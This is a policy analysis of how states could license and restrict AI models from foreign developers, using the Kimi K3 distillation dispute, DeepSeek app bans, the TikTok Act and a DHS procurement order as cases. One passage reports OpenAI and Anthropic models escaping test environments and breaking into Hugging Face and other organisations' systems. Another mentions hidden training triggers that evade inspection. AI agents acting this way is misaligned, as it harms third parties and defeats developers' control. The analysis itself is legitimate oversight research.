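On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distill their own models, but American developers forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

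Kratsios said that Moonshot had an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and kept changing its access methods to avoid detection. He also said that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* notes that he published no evidence. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau is formally investigating whether Chinese firms have gained access to advanced American chips.

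Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that, for the accusation to be true, Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who called the accusation reckless and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

China's commerce ministry also rejected the claims, in a statement translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened to take "all measures necessary" if the United States harmed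 China's interests.

The 15-day argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs. It is weaker against the possibility that Moonshot used those outputs in a short final stage of training or had distilled earlier American models for months, and it has no bearing on the chips.

Testing the finished model is unlikely to show whether it was distilled from a rival's. If K3 writes like Anthropic's Claude, Moonshot may have distilled Claude, or it may have collected web pages full of Claude's answers, as DeepSeek said had happened with OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on the hardest cyber tasks. This is possible because a model can learn little about hacking from a rival that refuses to help with it, but a developer that had put less work into hacking would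 get the same results.

A government can get better evidence from domestic companies. Anthropic, for example, has records of who used its models, how they paid and what they asked. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese laboratory of campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities" (Michigan Public (2026)), and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such records can show that someone bought answers in bulk, but an investigator would need the training data, an insider or an intercepted message to prove that a developer then trained on those answers.

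Chips can also be traced through sellers, shippers and data centre operators. American officials can demand Nvidia's sales records, and they have a better chance of getting help in Thailand than in China. But delivery records show only where the servers went. Kratsios's use of "likely" in his post suggests that he was inferring what Moonshot had run on them.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models, and wrote that its model "appears" to run on advanced American chips. Findings like these may be enough to open an investigation, but they are a weak basis for revoking a licence, particularly if the developer cannot see the evidence and answer it.

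A licensing law could require domestic AI companies, chip sellers and cloud providers to keep the relevant records and report suspicious customers, so that the authority has evidence it can show to a court. The law should also require the authority to give the developer at least a summary of any secret evidence.

### Whether EU law covers testing before release

European officials face a similar problem with American developers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic reported that some of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

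The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies gave it documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The office asked the providers, among other things, whether their models ran in environments the models could not break out of.

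On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The obstacle is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before release. Several lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should change the Act to cover models still in testing.

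The Commission has some room to argue that the exemption does not apply. It does not fit if the company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and the agents did act on real computers. But the Act defines that phrase as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. A test that the developer meant to keep in a simulation, but failed to, probably does not meet that definition.

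Article 55 offers a better route, because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks extends to risks from developing a model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the Commission would be penalising a company with models on the European market for overlooking in its risk assessment what could go wrong in testing, rather than regulating the test itself. The courts have not ruled on this argument, and it would not help with a developer that had never offered a model in Europe.

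According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations in the EU, because that would give it a much stronger claim to act. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris.

A drafter can avoid most of these arguments by ending the research exemption when a test affects the computers of someone who did not consent. The law could then require the developer to report the incident within a few days if the victim is in the country, or if the developer offers any model there.

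Even a clear duty works only if somebody reports the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents, but a less open developer might not. The AI Office can interview a company's staff, has set up a tool for whistleblowers, and is adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek (Fortune (2026)). But an engineer in Hangzhou who writes to the Office about a failed test takes a far greater personal risk than one in San Francisco.

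### How medicines law deals with foreign factories

The United States imports many of its medicines, and testing the finished drugs is not enough to keep patients safe. In 2007 and 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, reached American patients from a plant in Changzhou, China, and officials linked it to as many as 81 deaths. The contaminant resembled heparin so closely that the standard tests missed it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never inspected the plant because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name.

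Foreign factories that make drugs for the American market must register with the FDA, name an agent in the United States and accept inspections. The FDA cannot force its way into a factory in China, but since 2012 the law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection. Adulterated drugs may not enter the country, so officials can turn a shipment away without proving that anything is wrong with it. The FDA keeps a public list of firms that have refused inspection, and its officers can detain their products without examining them.

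The rule works because the government has the power to enforce its penalty. The factory owner can refuse inspection, but then loses American customers. The Chinese government also has a reason to let inspectors in, since a refusal would hurt its exporters.

FDA inspection of foreign factories is far from perfect. In the early 2010s China held up visas for additional FDA inspectors, and the dispute eased only after Vice President Joe Biden raised it in Beijing in December 2013. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found in 2019 that the FDA often gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice and relied on translators supplied by the factories. That much notice gives managers time to clean up before inspectors arrive. In 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

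American regulators have used the same kind of pressure to see company records in China. For more than a decade, China kept them from inspecting the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies with shares in New York. A 2020 law put those shares, including Alibaba's, at risk of a trading ban. In 2022 China relented and let American inspectors examine the audit files in Hong Kong. Training records are more sensitive than audit files, but the case shows that China will sometimes let foreign regulators inspect company records when access to the market is valuable enough.

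### Inspecting a training run

An AI law could copy the 2012 rule almost word for word. A model would count as unapproved if its developer delayed, denied or limited an inspection of the premises, records or staff involved in training it. An American authority could then bar cloud providers and app stores from offering the model, which would matter to any developer that earned money in the United States.

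An inspector can watch a drug factory make its next batch, but a developer trains a particular model only once and may have finished before it applies for approval. An inspector who arrives after training can still examine the security of the weights, interview staff, and read the logs of incidents and internal use, but has to rely on records to check the training itself.

Some training records are difficult to fake. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep these checkpoints and the data used between them. An inspector could pick a checkpoint, repeat the training that followed it, and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. The last checkpoint would have to match the model on sale.

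Repeating part of a training run need not take much computing power. One percent of V4-Pro's estimated main run would be about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, which a thousand chips could repeat in about six days at the speed per chip that DeepSeek reported for V3. If the inspector split that 1 percent into 20 short stretches chosen at random, and the developer had falsified a tenth of the run, the chance of catching at least one false stretch would be about 88 percent.

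Two honest runs on the same data can differ slightly because of how the chips round numbers, so the inspector has to allow small differences, and a developer might hide changes within that margin. A random sample could also easily miss a short burst of extra training that removed safeguards or added a hidden trigger, so the inspector should repeat the final stages in full. The records also don't cover experiments on a second cluster that the developer never mentioned. To find such a cluster, the authority would need a reliable count of the developer's chips, and the dispute over GB300s in Thailand shows how hard that is to get. A law would also have to require the records before training began, because nobody can recreate them for older models.

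An inspection of this kind could have settled much of the argument about Kimi K3. Inspectors could have searched the training data for large collections of Claude's answers. But Moonshot would have had to show its most valuable secrets to officials of a government that was accusing it of theft. The company might more readily accept a private inspector, such as one of the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations, or a secure room in a third country where inspectors could run their checks but take nothing away. Chinese law could still forbid taking the records out of China.

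The law needs a default for developers that refuse inspection. The authority could assume that an uninspected model exceeds the computation threshold and that outsiders may already have its weights, then use its own tests to decide whether to allow the model and on what conditions. For instance, it might let a hospital run the model on a closed network but refuse a company that wanted to connect it to the public internet. The developer could get those conditions lifted by allowing an inspection.

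## Cutting off an online service through app stores and network blocks

A developer that refuses inspection or ignores a decision may still have millions of users in the country. DeepSeek runs its chat service on servers in China, so a foreign authority that wants to stop it has to rely on DeepSeek itself or on app stores and internet providers.

Several privacy regulators tried to restrict DeepSeek's app in 2025. They acted to protect personal data and did not assess whether the model was dangerous. Their cases are still relevant to AI licensing because an authority with a safety complaint would have to deal with the same developer and app stores.

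### From a request to a network block

The authority can start by asking the developer to comply or withdraw. If that fails, it can ask or order app stores to remove the app, or order internet providers to block the service.

| Step | Legal power the authority needs | What users can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the developer | None, though a request carries more weight if a fine or ban could follow | Use everything, unless the developer agrees |
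| Notice to the app store | A right to report illegal content, which everyone has in the EU | Use everything, unless the store agrees |
| Order to the app store | A law that lets the authority or a court give stores binding orders | Keep an installed app, use the website, or install the Android app from a file |
| Order to internet providers | A law that allows blocking, often with a court's approval | Use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, or a copy of the model that another company hosts |

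After a store removes an app, people who already have it can keep using it until the developer changes its service and the old version stops working. Removal also doesn't stop people whose phones came with the service. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that found DeepSeek preloaded on, or built into, Chinese smartphones in several regions, including some Huawei phones. Nor does removing DeepSeek's app affect other companies' apps that use its models through the API.

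### The Berlin notices

Meike Kamp, the Berlin data protection commissioner, took the first two steps. Under the GDPR, a company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the authority in the headquarters' country. DeepSeek had no European branch, so Kamp could act herself, according to The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025).

On 6 May 2025 Kamp, the Berlin data protection commissioner, gave DeepSeek three options: take its apps out of the German stores, stop transferring users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (BlnBDI, 2025), a press release from her office, sets out these options. The GDPR's conditions require protection equivalent to the EU's, and the EU has never recognised China as providing it. Without that recognition, a company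 can rely on contracts and other safeguards, but DeepSeek did not convince Kamp that its users' data was safe.

DeepSeek refused all three. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China.

On 27 June she reported the app as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The reports went to the Irish subsidiaries that run Apple's and Google's stores in Europe. Article 16 requires companies that host other people's content, including app stores, to let anyone report content as illegal and to decide on each report promptly and carefully, but they do not have to agree with it. Regulators normally punish GDPR breaches with fines, and heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* called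 blocking an app a novelty.

By August, Google had answered, "We don't intend to remove the app", according to Pulse-Z, while Apple had not replied. Kamp's annual report (BlnBDI, *Jahresbericht 2025*) confirms that both companies eventually refused to remove it. In January 2026, seven months after the notices, Christakis and Raj found that the app was still in both German stores.

Kamp planned to file a complaint next under Article 20 of the DSA, which requires platforms to reconsider such decisions. If that failed, she could try dispute settlement under Article 21. Neither step would force Apple or Google to remove the app, because the companies decide complaints themselves and a settlement body cannot bind them.

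### Asking stores to judge data transfers

Christakis argues in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that Kamp may have relied on the wrong part of the GDPR. Under European regulators' guidelines, a data flow counts as a transfer only if an organisation covered by the GDPR passes the data to another organisation outside the EU. A Berliner who types a question into the app sends it straight to DeepSeek, with no European organisation in between. DeepSeek would still have to follow the GDPR's other rules, such as those on security and the legal basis for using the data.

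Kamp's office also found that DeepSeek passes users' data to Chinese data processors, companies that handle data on its behalf. This could count as a transfer even if the user's original message does not, because the data moves between two organisations.

A privacy lawyer could argue this either way, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to an app store. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, a summary of another article by Christakis, warns that notices like Kamp's make Apple and Google decide complex privacy disputes. The stores could also drop an app in Germany and keep it in France without any court ruling.

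Apple and Google risked little by refusing. A platform can lose its legal protection for hosting illegal content once it knows about it. But under Article 16, a notice establishes that knowledge only if a diligent company can see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A dispute about transfer rules and the powers of Chinese authorities hardly meets that standard.

Christakis would prefer a binding order to the store under Article 9 of the DSA, as a last resort against developers that have no EU base and refuse to cooperate. The store would have to tell the authority whether it had complied, and a court could review the order. However, Article 9 only regulates the form of such orders and what happens after a platform receives one, so the power to issue them has to come from another law. The GDPR gives authorities power over those who process the data. Apple and Google do not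 process DeepSeek's chats, which may be why Kamp sent notices rather than orders.

German privacy regulators have little experience with these orders. The Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste, the German office that coordinates the DSA, received 19 Article 9 orders through its portal in 2025, according to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026). They came from gambling, media and police authorities, none from a data protection authority. The count is incomplete, partly because authorities don't have to report some orders in criminal cases.

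The EU Court of Justice's December 2025 ruling in *Russmedia* may give privacy regulators another route. The court held an online marketplace responsible under the GDPR for personal data in a user's advertisement. A platform facing a GDPR claim may now be unable to rely on the DSA's protections, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*. The ruling probably does not help much against DeepSeek, because the personal data is in users' chats and not in the app store's listing.

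### Italy's ban and South Korea's suspension

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a stronger power than Kamp did. The GDPR lets an authority ban a company from processing personal data, and the Garante imposed such a ban on DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, two days after sending it a first set of questions. DeepSeek had replied that it had no plans to enter the Italian market and had already removed its app from Italian app stores. The Garante found that the website still worked, so DeepSeek was still serving Italians.

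The order bound only DeepSeek. The app was already gone from the app stores, so the order's main practical effect should have been to close the website to Italians. That depended on DeepSeek complying, and the website stayed reachable.

DeepSeek rewrote its privacy policy. The version of 14 February had a European section that gave DeepSeek's legal grounds for using data, listed users' rights and acknowledged that data was stored in China, but DeepSeek did not move the data. Christakis and Raj found no clear way for Europeans to keep their chats out of training, but Christakis later quoted an opt-out from the policy and mentioned a setting for it. Even if the setting exists, European regulators cannot easily check that DeepSeek respects it.

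DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts.

Acting under the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, recommended a suspension of new downloads of the DeepSeek app rather than a ban. The suspension began on 15 February 2025 and lasted ten weeks, during which people who already had the app could keep using it. The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent users' questions, without their consent, to Beijing Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the same group as TikTok.

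DeepSeek made several changes before downloads resumed:

- On 17 March it let users keep their questions out of AI training.
- On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean.
- On 10 April it stopped sending new data to Volcano Engine.
- During the inspection it added an age check and fixed security flaws.

The PIPC's recommendations became binding once DeepSeek accepted them. They required the company to delete the data it had already sent and to report on its compliance within 60 days. The PIPC planned to inspect DeepSeek at least twice a year.

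The PIPC is known for toughness partly because it ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, as Christakis and Raj note. But it also asked less of DeepSeek than Kamp did. DeepSeek could add an opt-out and translate a policy in a few weeks, whereas meeting Kamp's demands might have meant storing Europeans' data outside China. DeepSeek also reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when regulators in more than a dozen countries began questioning it.

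None of the Korean changes affected what the model could do, so DeepSeek could have made all of them and still offered a model that helped people write malware.

### How much the restrictions reduced use

There is little good evidence that the Italian or Korean action reduced use of DeepSeek. In South Korea, the app was already losing users before the suspension on 15 February. Mobile Index, a Korean service that tracks app use, counted about 190,000 daily users on 28 January and about 75,000 on 4 February. A further fall after the suspension would therefore not show that the suspension caused it.

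Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation did not slow DeepSeek's growth worldwide, citing a 960 percent rise in downloads in the nine months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. But that figure counts downloads of model files from Hugging Face, so it does not measure how many people used the app.

Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, but only a small share in Europe and North America. Regulation may have contributed to its small share in the West, but so may competition, since Europeans could already use ChatGPT, while American AI services are restricted or unavailable in China, Belarus and Russia.

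There is better evidence from 2023, when OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks while it made changes after the Garante acted against ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing blocks rose at the same time. So skilled users seem to bypass a block within days, even when the developer itself enforces it.

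### Blocking the service on the network

If the developer will not cooperate, the authority can have internet providers block the service. India did this in June 2020 with TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, under a law that lets the government block online content on grounds such as national security. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian stores, and providers blocked its traffic, so the app stopped working even for people who had already installed it.

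The EU's open internet rules generally forbid internet providers to block a particular service unless a law, or an order made under one, requires it, so an authority cannot get DeepSeek blocked just by asking providers to do it. In *UPC Telekabel*, a 2014 copyright case, the Court of Justice accepted that a court could order a provider to block a website even though some users would get round it. The block had to at least make access difficult and seriously discourage people from trying, without needlessly cutting off lawful material.

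Under the DSA, a court can temporarily restrict access to an online service that keeps breaking the Act, but only if the breach causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

The DSA can apply directly to a chatbot. The European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. DeepSeek's chatbot can also search the web, so the DSA might cover it too, although the strictest duties apply only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

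Internet providers have two common ways to block a service. They can refuse to look up the numerical address behind a name such as deepseek.com, but users can get round this in a minute by switching to another company's lookup service. They can also block the address itself, which is harder to avoid without a VPN but can also block other websites that share it. In October 2024, Italy's system for blocking pirated broadcasts cut off part of Google Drive for several hours.

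A service can also move to a new address. During Brazil's block of X in 2024, the company switched its traffic to Cloudflare, a network that carries many other websites, and some Brazilians could use X again until the company switched back. The judge had also threatened fines of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for people who used a VPN to reach X. Fines that large would be far out of proportion for someone using a blocked AI service to get help with an essay.

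Blocking all of deepseek.com would also cut off the API, so software that depends on it would fail without warning. The authority should therefore specify which addresses to block.

### The TikTok statute

In 2020, President Trump tried to ban TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat under an economic emergency law. Federal judges blocked the orders, in TikTok's case partly because that law does not let a president restrict the exchange of informational materials. In April 2024, Congress passed a statute for this purpose, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act.

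The Act names TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance. It gave ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to sell the app to an owner free of Chinese control. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well advanced. After the deadline, companies in the United States may not distribute or update the app through an app store, or host it on their servers. The Act puts no duty on companies that only provide internet access, and it does not punish users.

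The maximum penalty for a store or hosting company is $5,000 for each American user who accesses, keeps or updates the app because of the violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a company that kept serving all of them could in theory have owed $850 billion.

TikTok argued that the Act violated freedom of speech. The Supreme Court upheld the Act without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then treated the Act as content-neutral, because the government's concern about China collecting data on 170 million Americans did not depend on which videos they watched.

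A content-neutral law is valid if it serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found that the Act met this test, noting that TikTok could keep operating if ByteDance sold it. The Court did not rely on the government's other argument, that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow.

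TikTok went offline in the United States late on 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump, who was about to take office again, promised to delay enforcement. Although he had said he would not enforce the law, Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February. Both companies later turned down Kamp's notices about a far less popular app, but those notices carried no penalty, whereas a future administration might have tried to collect billions under the Act.

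On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He then extended the pause several times, although the Act allows only one extension and sets conditions for it. The Attorney General also told Apple, Google and other companies in letters that they had broken no law and that the government was giving up any claims against them.

In January 2026, ByteDance transferred much of TikTok's American business to a joint venture and kept a 19.9 percent stake. The Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from the adversary country hold at least 20 percent of it.

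The president can extend the Act to other apps, but probably not to a chatbot like DeepSeek's. The Act covers only services with more than a million monthly users where people can see content that other users have posted, and a chatbot answers each user privately.

The Commerce Department has a separate power over foreign technology that threatens national security. In 2024 it used that power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating it. DeepSeek's American users could raise stronger free speech objections to such a ban than Kaspersky's customers could. The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek, described in KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026), applies only to civilian federal agencies.

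### Writing similar powers into model approval

Requiring approval for models would remove much of the difficulty in the Berlin case. Apple could not easily tell whether DeepSeek's data transfers broke European law. It could check in minutes whether a public register listed V4-Pro as approved, so a notice about a missing approval would need no detailed legal examination. The EU's AI Act creates no such register, though a formal Commission decision to restrict a model would also be simple for the stores to check.

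The duties the TikTok Act places on app stores and hosting companies would suit an approval regime for AI models well, because the government can enforce them without serving papers on the developer.

But an app store cannot tell which model an app uses on a remote server. The law should make app makers declare the models they use, much as Chinese companies must display a filed model's number. Stores would check each declaration against the register. A penalty of $5,000 per user would be far too harsh on a store if the maker of a homework app had lied to it about the model, so the penalty should apply only when the store knew the declaration was false or failed to check it.

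The Act's ban on hosting was a serious threat to TikTok because the app relied on American servers. DeepSeek runs its service from China, so the same ban would leave its website working. The law would need a power to block access to the website, and a court should approve each use because of the risk to other websites. The authority may not need this power often, because a developer that has lost the app stores and its business customers already has a strong reason to negotiate.

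The TikTok Act's 270 days could serve as the wind-down period after an ordinary license refusal. An emergency order would have to bind app stores at once, so a court hearing should follow within days. The licensing law could also copy the Act's rule that users can ask for a copy of their data before the ban takes effect, since people may have months of work stored in a chatbot.

An American authority would also need to choose its reasons carefully. If it refused a model because the model could help carry out cyberattacks, it could argue, as the government did in the TikTok case, that its concern had nothing to do with anyone's opinions. If it relied on CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, a court would probably treat the refusal as based on viewpoint and apply a much stricter test. DeepSeek's American users have First Amendment rights, even though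 DeepSeek may have none as a foreign company operating abroad.

Congress should also prepare for a president who does not want to enforce the law. Courts rarely order the executive branch to bring a case, but Congress could let state attorneys general sue the stores. It could also require the president to publish reasons for any pause in enforcement, and make the pause expire after a fixed period unless Congress renews it. If Congress also specified that a promise not to enforce the law is no defence in a later case, a store would have to consider what the next administration might do before restoring an unapproved app.

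## Controlling model weights that can be downloaded

Removing DeepSeek's app from app stores and blocking its website would leave every downloaded copy of V4-Pro working, because those copies do not depend on DeepSeek's servers.

The weights are also quick to copy. The August version is 893 gigabytes, which takes about two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection and fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on 4chan, and Meta's takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub did not stop the copies from spreading. An authority trying to recall V4-Pro would have a harder time than Meta did, because DeepSeek published the weights deliberately and lets anyone redistribute them.

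The authority can still give orders to organisations in the country that supply or use the copies.

| Who receives the order | What it would require | How the authority could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud that offers the model | Withdraw the model, or offer it only with certain safeguards | Read the catalogue, buy access and run tests | Customers who rent plain servers and load their own copy |
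| Repository that distributes it | Delete the files and known copies | Search the site and compare file fingerprints | Earlier downloads, foreign sites, altered versions |
| Company that runs it | Stop, disclose the use, or meet conditions | Software inventories, signed statements, inspections | Companies that hide it, private individuals, criminals |
| Public body that buys it | Stop buying it and remove it | Suppliers' declarations, the body's own network records | Private use |

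### Clouds and repositories

A cloud provider's catalogue is public, so an official could see in minutes whether Microsoft had withdrawn V4-Pro. Checking the model's safeguards takes longer. The official could buy access under another name, send a set of dangerous requests, and compare the answers with those from the version the authority approved.

Cloud companies also rent out plain servers, and they often cannot see what customers run on them. The law could require the companies to scan customers' disks for V4-Pro's fingerprint, but this would be very intrusive and would miss altered copies. A more reasonable rule would require customers who rent very large machines to declare which models they use, with a penalty for lying. Cloud companies know who rents machines big enough for V4-Pro, but not whether those customers run it or another large model.

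Repositories are easier to inspect than rented servers, but removing every copy of a model from them is harder. Hugging Face's chief executive counted more than 500 adapted versions of DeepSeek's R1 within about a week of its release in January 2025. Each has a different fingerprint, but most uploaders name the original model on the page, so the site could find those versions by their labels. Anyone who wanted to keep a copy online could leave the label off. Americans could also download the files from ModelScope, Alibaba's repository in China, unless a court blocked that too.

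An order to a repository therefore works best before the developer uploads anything. In the 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, an authority with the right power could have ordered Hugging Face not to accept the files. Determined users would still have found them abroad, but casual users and companies that avoid unfamiliar sites would have had more trouble getting them.

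### The federal order against DeepSeek

The US government has acted against DeepSeek's models mainly as a buyer. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The public learned of the order only when DHS filed a notice on 19 October, which the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the next day.

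Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the notice at length. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order, numbered 2026-01, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. He acted on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that reviews risky suppliers. The order requires civilian agencies in the executive branch to:

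- exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces
- remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order exempts the agencies' national security systems and the systems that hold their most sensitive intelligence. A December 2025 law had already targeted the use of DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites.

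Both duties took effect immediately. An agency had 60 days to ask for an exception by showing, for example, that removal would hurt a critical function, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide. Agencies could also request more time to comply, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September. The notice became public only after that, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026), so a supplier that first heard of the order in October was too late to help its customer ask for an exception.

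DHS gave several reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access private companies' systems. Its service collects personal information and may track users, and government employees could send it sensitive data. DHS also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cited research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app. DHS did not allege that anyone had stolen federal data through DeepSeek. China objected the day the notice appeared (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*).

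Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. If an agency used the copy of V4-Pro on Azure, its questions would go to Microsoft instead. Only the warning about malware and vulnerabilities clearly applies to the weights, and some evidence supports it. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested R1's published weights and found severe flaws in 19 percent of the code it wrote. The share rose to 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training, but the flaws would be just as dangerous if the model ran on an American server.

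### What counts as "developed using" DeepSeek

The order's wording on third-party products makes it much broader than a ban on an app. The first state bans, in early 2025, were narrower. New York's, for instance, covered DeepSeek's app on state devices and networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

But it is hard to tell where the federal order stops, a problem that Brand and Lambert raised about adapted models:

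- A chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's API is covered. So, almost certainly, is a product built on Microsoft's hosted copy.
- R1 1776 is probably covered too. The American company Perplexity made it in 2025 by retraining R1 to answer questions that China censors.
- An American model trained partly on text that V4-Pro wrote is a doubtful case.
- Accounting software whose programmers got coding help from DeepSeek is literally "developed using" it, though DHS can hardly have meant to ban all such software.

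DHS could settle most of this by defining an "implementation" as either a copy of the weights, adapted or not, or a connection to a service that runs such a copy.

Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party products as a major tracking problem. Federal contracts leave much of the tracking to suppliers. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a standard clause forbids contractors to supply a banned product or use one in performing the contract, and requires them to check a government website for new orders. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) adds that a contractor must report a banned product within three business days of finding it. Within ten business days of that report, the contractor must submit another on what it is doing about the problem.

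Both law firms were writing about the only earlier order of this kind, which kept the Swiss software company Acronis out of American intelligence agencies. The clause requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they already know, but not to conduct an audit. That may be enough to find Acronis products, which carry the company's name, but a contractor could easily not know that one of its suppliers used V4-Pro. National Law Review also notes that contractors have to guess what counts as prohibited "use".

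An agency could get better information by asking for it in the contract. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued AI contract terms in October that agencies can use before the formal rules are ready (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Such terms could require every supplier to name the models in its product and report any change.

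DeepSeek would probably struggle to overturn the order in court. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the D.C. Circuit read the same Act broadly when it upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain.

### Whether private companies followed

The order does not ban private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Outside government, the regulations behind the order, published in the eCFR, require only federal contractors and their subcontractors to remove DeepSeek.

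There is not yet good evidence that other companies have dropped DeepSeek because of the order. Experts expected the order to influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose, according to The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). This is plausible, especially for companies that sell the same product to agencies and private customers and don't want to maintain two versions. Li (2026), in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology*, says the restrictions hurt American start-ups. That would suggest some of them are switching, but the article appeared in a Chinese state magazine with an obvious interest in showing that the restrictions hurt Americans.

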